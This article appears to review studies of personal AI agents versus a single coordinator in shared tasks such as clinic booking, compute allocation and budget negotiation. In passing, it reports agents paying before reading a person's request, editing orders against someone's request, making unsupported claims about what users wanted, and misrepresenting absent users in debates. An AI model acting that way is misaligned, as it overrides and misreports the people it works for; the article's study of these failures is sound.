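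In the software release, teams of Opus 5 agents did not need a coordinator once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. With that knowledge, they achieved about 96 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 92 per cent with a coordinator. The teams had lacked a common ranking, and it made little difference whether an agent or a human supplied it.

The personal assistants had a more mechanical problem. They almost always sent a person's request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent paid before receiving it. Giving a team lead the sole right to pay helped no more than running the scenario again. Blocking payment while the agent had unread messages helped much more, rescuing 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just repeated them. Agents also often edited the order against somebody's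 request or made unsupported claims about what a person wanted, and blocking payment doesn't directly stop either.

### How separate agents overtook the coordinator in the clinic

Each clinic scenario had 17 to 52 callers, and every caller had a separate agent. In one scenario, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has just started an antibiotic that interacts with it. He needs a blood test that day, so someone with a routine appointment has to reschedule.

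In half of the scenarios, the patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls, which different agents might answer. GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded with 93 per cent of patients when the facts came in one call and 57 per cent when they were spread over several. Its coordinator succeeded with 97 per cent and 93 per cent, respectively.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. For 80 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5's team failed in the scattered scenarios, some agent had all the facts about their urgency by the end of the morning. Opus 5's agents often booked such patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer an alternative, such as advice or a place on the waiting list. More messages would not have solved the problem either, since Opus 5's agents did better when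 they could not message one another and had to rely on the shared patient notes.

The most effective remedy was to instruct every agent to do three things: give an urgent patient a same-day appointment and nothing else; act on what it hears about a patient from another caller, such as a relative; and make the booking before it ends the call. With these instructions, the score of Opus 5's team rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above its coordinator's 84.3 per cent. The score of Sonnet 5's team rose from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent, above its coordinator's 74.2 per cent.

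This shows that agents with different users can work well together when they all apply the same rule. It doesn't show that separate agents are better at the job, because the coordinators did not have the extra instructions. The clinic already had a shared rule, which allocated urgent capacity by clinical need. The four researchers on the cluster would first have to agree on one.

### How the results were shared out

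A high total can hide the fact that one person got nothing. For the ten cluster scenarios with four users, Paliskara and colleagues therefore also calculated the Jain index, a standard measure of how evenly a group shares something. If *x*ᵢ is the proportion of what user *i* wanted that the user actually got, then for *n* users

index = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²))

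The index is 1 when everyone gets the same proportion. With four users it falls to 0.25 when one person gets everything. Opus 5 shared results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the OpenAI models did.

An even result is not always the fairest one. Suppose the group runs all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's ten, which together need 99 million of the 100 million tokens. Viktor's first few runs matter most, so he gets about 82 per cent of the value he wanted, while Omar and Rosa get nothing. The index is then 1.82² / (4 × 1.67), or about 0.5. But Omar and Rosa had both said their work could wait, so it would be odd to call this plan unfair to them. The index would matter more if Rosa had lost on several nights in a row, which a test of single nights cannot detect.

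The study also assumed that its users were honest. If Rosa learned that people who admit their work can wait always lose, she might stop admitting it. Both a coordinator that hears everybody and a team would then have worse information.

### What people found fair

Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people what they thought of such arrangements. Participants were most satisfied with joining the discussion themselves, less satisfied with a personal agent, and least satisfied with a single AI that wrote the budget alone. The personal agent's average score was about halfway between the other two. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, its score was 68 per cent of the way from the single AI's to that of joining the discussion. On fairness it was 82 per cent of the way, and the remaining difference was too small to rule out chance.

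The other speakers in the discussion were AI agents, so the study doesn't compare personal agents with a meeting of human beings. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer sending an agent or meeting other people. Taking part in person changed people's minds a little more than sending an agent did. Participants moved an average of 15.4 per cent of their own budget between priorities after a discussion, and 13.9 per cent after sending an agent.

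The 5,947 simulated negotiations showed why a personal agent might be less fair than it feels. Each negotiation had five agents, and the researchers randomly varied the instructions, the speaking order and the model. They measured a person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one that person wanted. If Rosa wants to split a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 per cent for each, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

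Longer messages and less cooperation were not the only things that helped. People also got closer to what they wanted if their agents spoke later or stated their preferences in numbers. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. The 6,000 negotiations between Gemini models confirmed this pattern and give an idea of its size:

| Change | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
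|---|---|
| Having an agent in the negotiation at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Lowest instead of highest cooperativeness | about 3.1 |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |

The first row compares a person's own group with other groups that discussed the same topic. Someone with a long-winded agent could therefore gain about 50% more from being represented than people usually did. Participants also liked their agents more, compared with taking part themselves, when the agents were less cooperative. So everyone has a reason to send a pushier agent, but if they all do, the discussions get longer and nobody gains an advantage. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

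The agents had the opposite problem in an earlier experiment, where they had no money to divide and instead drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to get real disagreement.

### Agents whose users are away

Low and colleagues' deliberation platform shows how personal agents behave when their users are mostly absent. When they analysed it, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

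Its agents wrote opinions that were too similar. On a statistical measure of text similarity, opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, and those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions in one debate began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on outside systems were just as similar. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the exact difference between the two averages is uncertain, but giving each person a separate agent clearly doesn't guarantee distinct opinions.

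Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of combining the opinions into a group statement, using two language models as judges. The platform's own method, in which agents write statements and rank one another's, was the most representative in this comparison. But the most practical statements came from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific. Low and colleagues report that the agents did not recognise these statements as their own. The judges also disagreed sharply. One preferred the specific statement to an ordinary summary 26 per cent of the time, and the other 87 per cent.

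Users could correct anything their agents had written, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents the platform hosted had ever revised an opinion. Correcting an agent's memory affects only what it writes later, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in thirty debates has to find and fix all thirty. This is a serious problem for "one person, one bot", which relies on owners to step in when it matters. One careful member can catch a shared agent's mistake for the whole group, while people with personal agents each have to check their own.

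### Why the two main studies agree

The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict, even though Paliskara and colleagues' seem to favor one agent and Anthis and colleagues' seem to favor many. Paliskara and colleagues counted finished jobs and booked patients, and no user rated anything. Anthis and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were and whether the process was fair. The budgets in their study had no right answer, and they say that their simple task makes changes in group outcomes hard to identify. A group could well finish less work under an arrangement its members consider fairer.

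The two studies also tested different arrangements. In the budget study, a separate model, the Policy Writer, turned the personal agents' discussion into a single budget. The teams on the cluster had no coordinator until the researchers added a lead. Participants in the budget study therefore preferred a mixture of personal agents and a common coordinator to a single AI, and on the cluster a similar mixture did far better than agents on their own.

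One experiment could measure both results and fairness. Real groups of four would share something they care about, such as computing time for their own work, over several weeks. Each group would try a coordinator, separate agents, and separate agents with a coordinator, in random order and with the same priority rule. The researchers would record the value of the work each person finished. They would also ask everyone how fair the process was, once before they knew the result and again after they had seen what they lost under each arrangement. Each group would then vote on which arrangement to keep.

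The people who lost most would be the most informative. If they still preferred personal agents after learning that a coordinator would have finished twice as much of their work, we should take that seriously as a wish for someone on their side. If they changed their minds, their earlier ratings probably reflected not knowing how much work they were giving up. Some groups should also include a member with a much stronger agent, because nobody has yet tested Kulveit's worry on people with a real stake in the outcome.

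### Personal agents with a common coordinator

Until someone runs that experiment, the mixed design looks like the best choice for groups that must decide together. On the cluster, each researcher would have an agent that learns what their jobs are for and argues for them. A coordinator would hear all four agents and divide the tokens under a rule the researchers agreed on. Each agent could then check the division and tell its user if the coordinator had misapplied the rule.

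The design needs some protection against agents that dominate the discussion. Anthis and colleagues suggest a speaking budget, which limits how often an agent may speak. The group could also limit the length of messages, change the speaking order every night and give everyone the same model. The group can easily arrange this on the cluster, but a citizen negotiating with a bank would need a regulator to require it.

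Personal agents also use a lot of tokens. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, well over half of the total for all the arrangements. A group that is short of tokens might use personal agents only for disputed jobs. Agents that only need to avoid interfering with one another may not need a coordinator, since a shared priority list or a block on unread messages can be enough.

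Whoever writes the coordinator's instructions has a great deal of power in this design. The lead that did so well on the cluster was told to treat "a zero allocation" as "a normal, defensible outcome". In some versions, the users' agents were also told to follow its decision and not reopen it. Nadia might happily agree to such terms, since her jobs would usually come first. Rosa might agree only if nobody could go three nights in a row without an allocation, and the group would have to decide how much finished work to give up for that guarantee.
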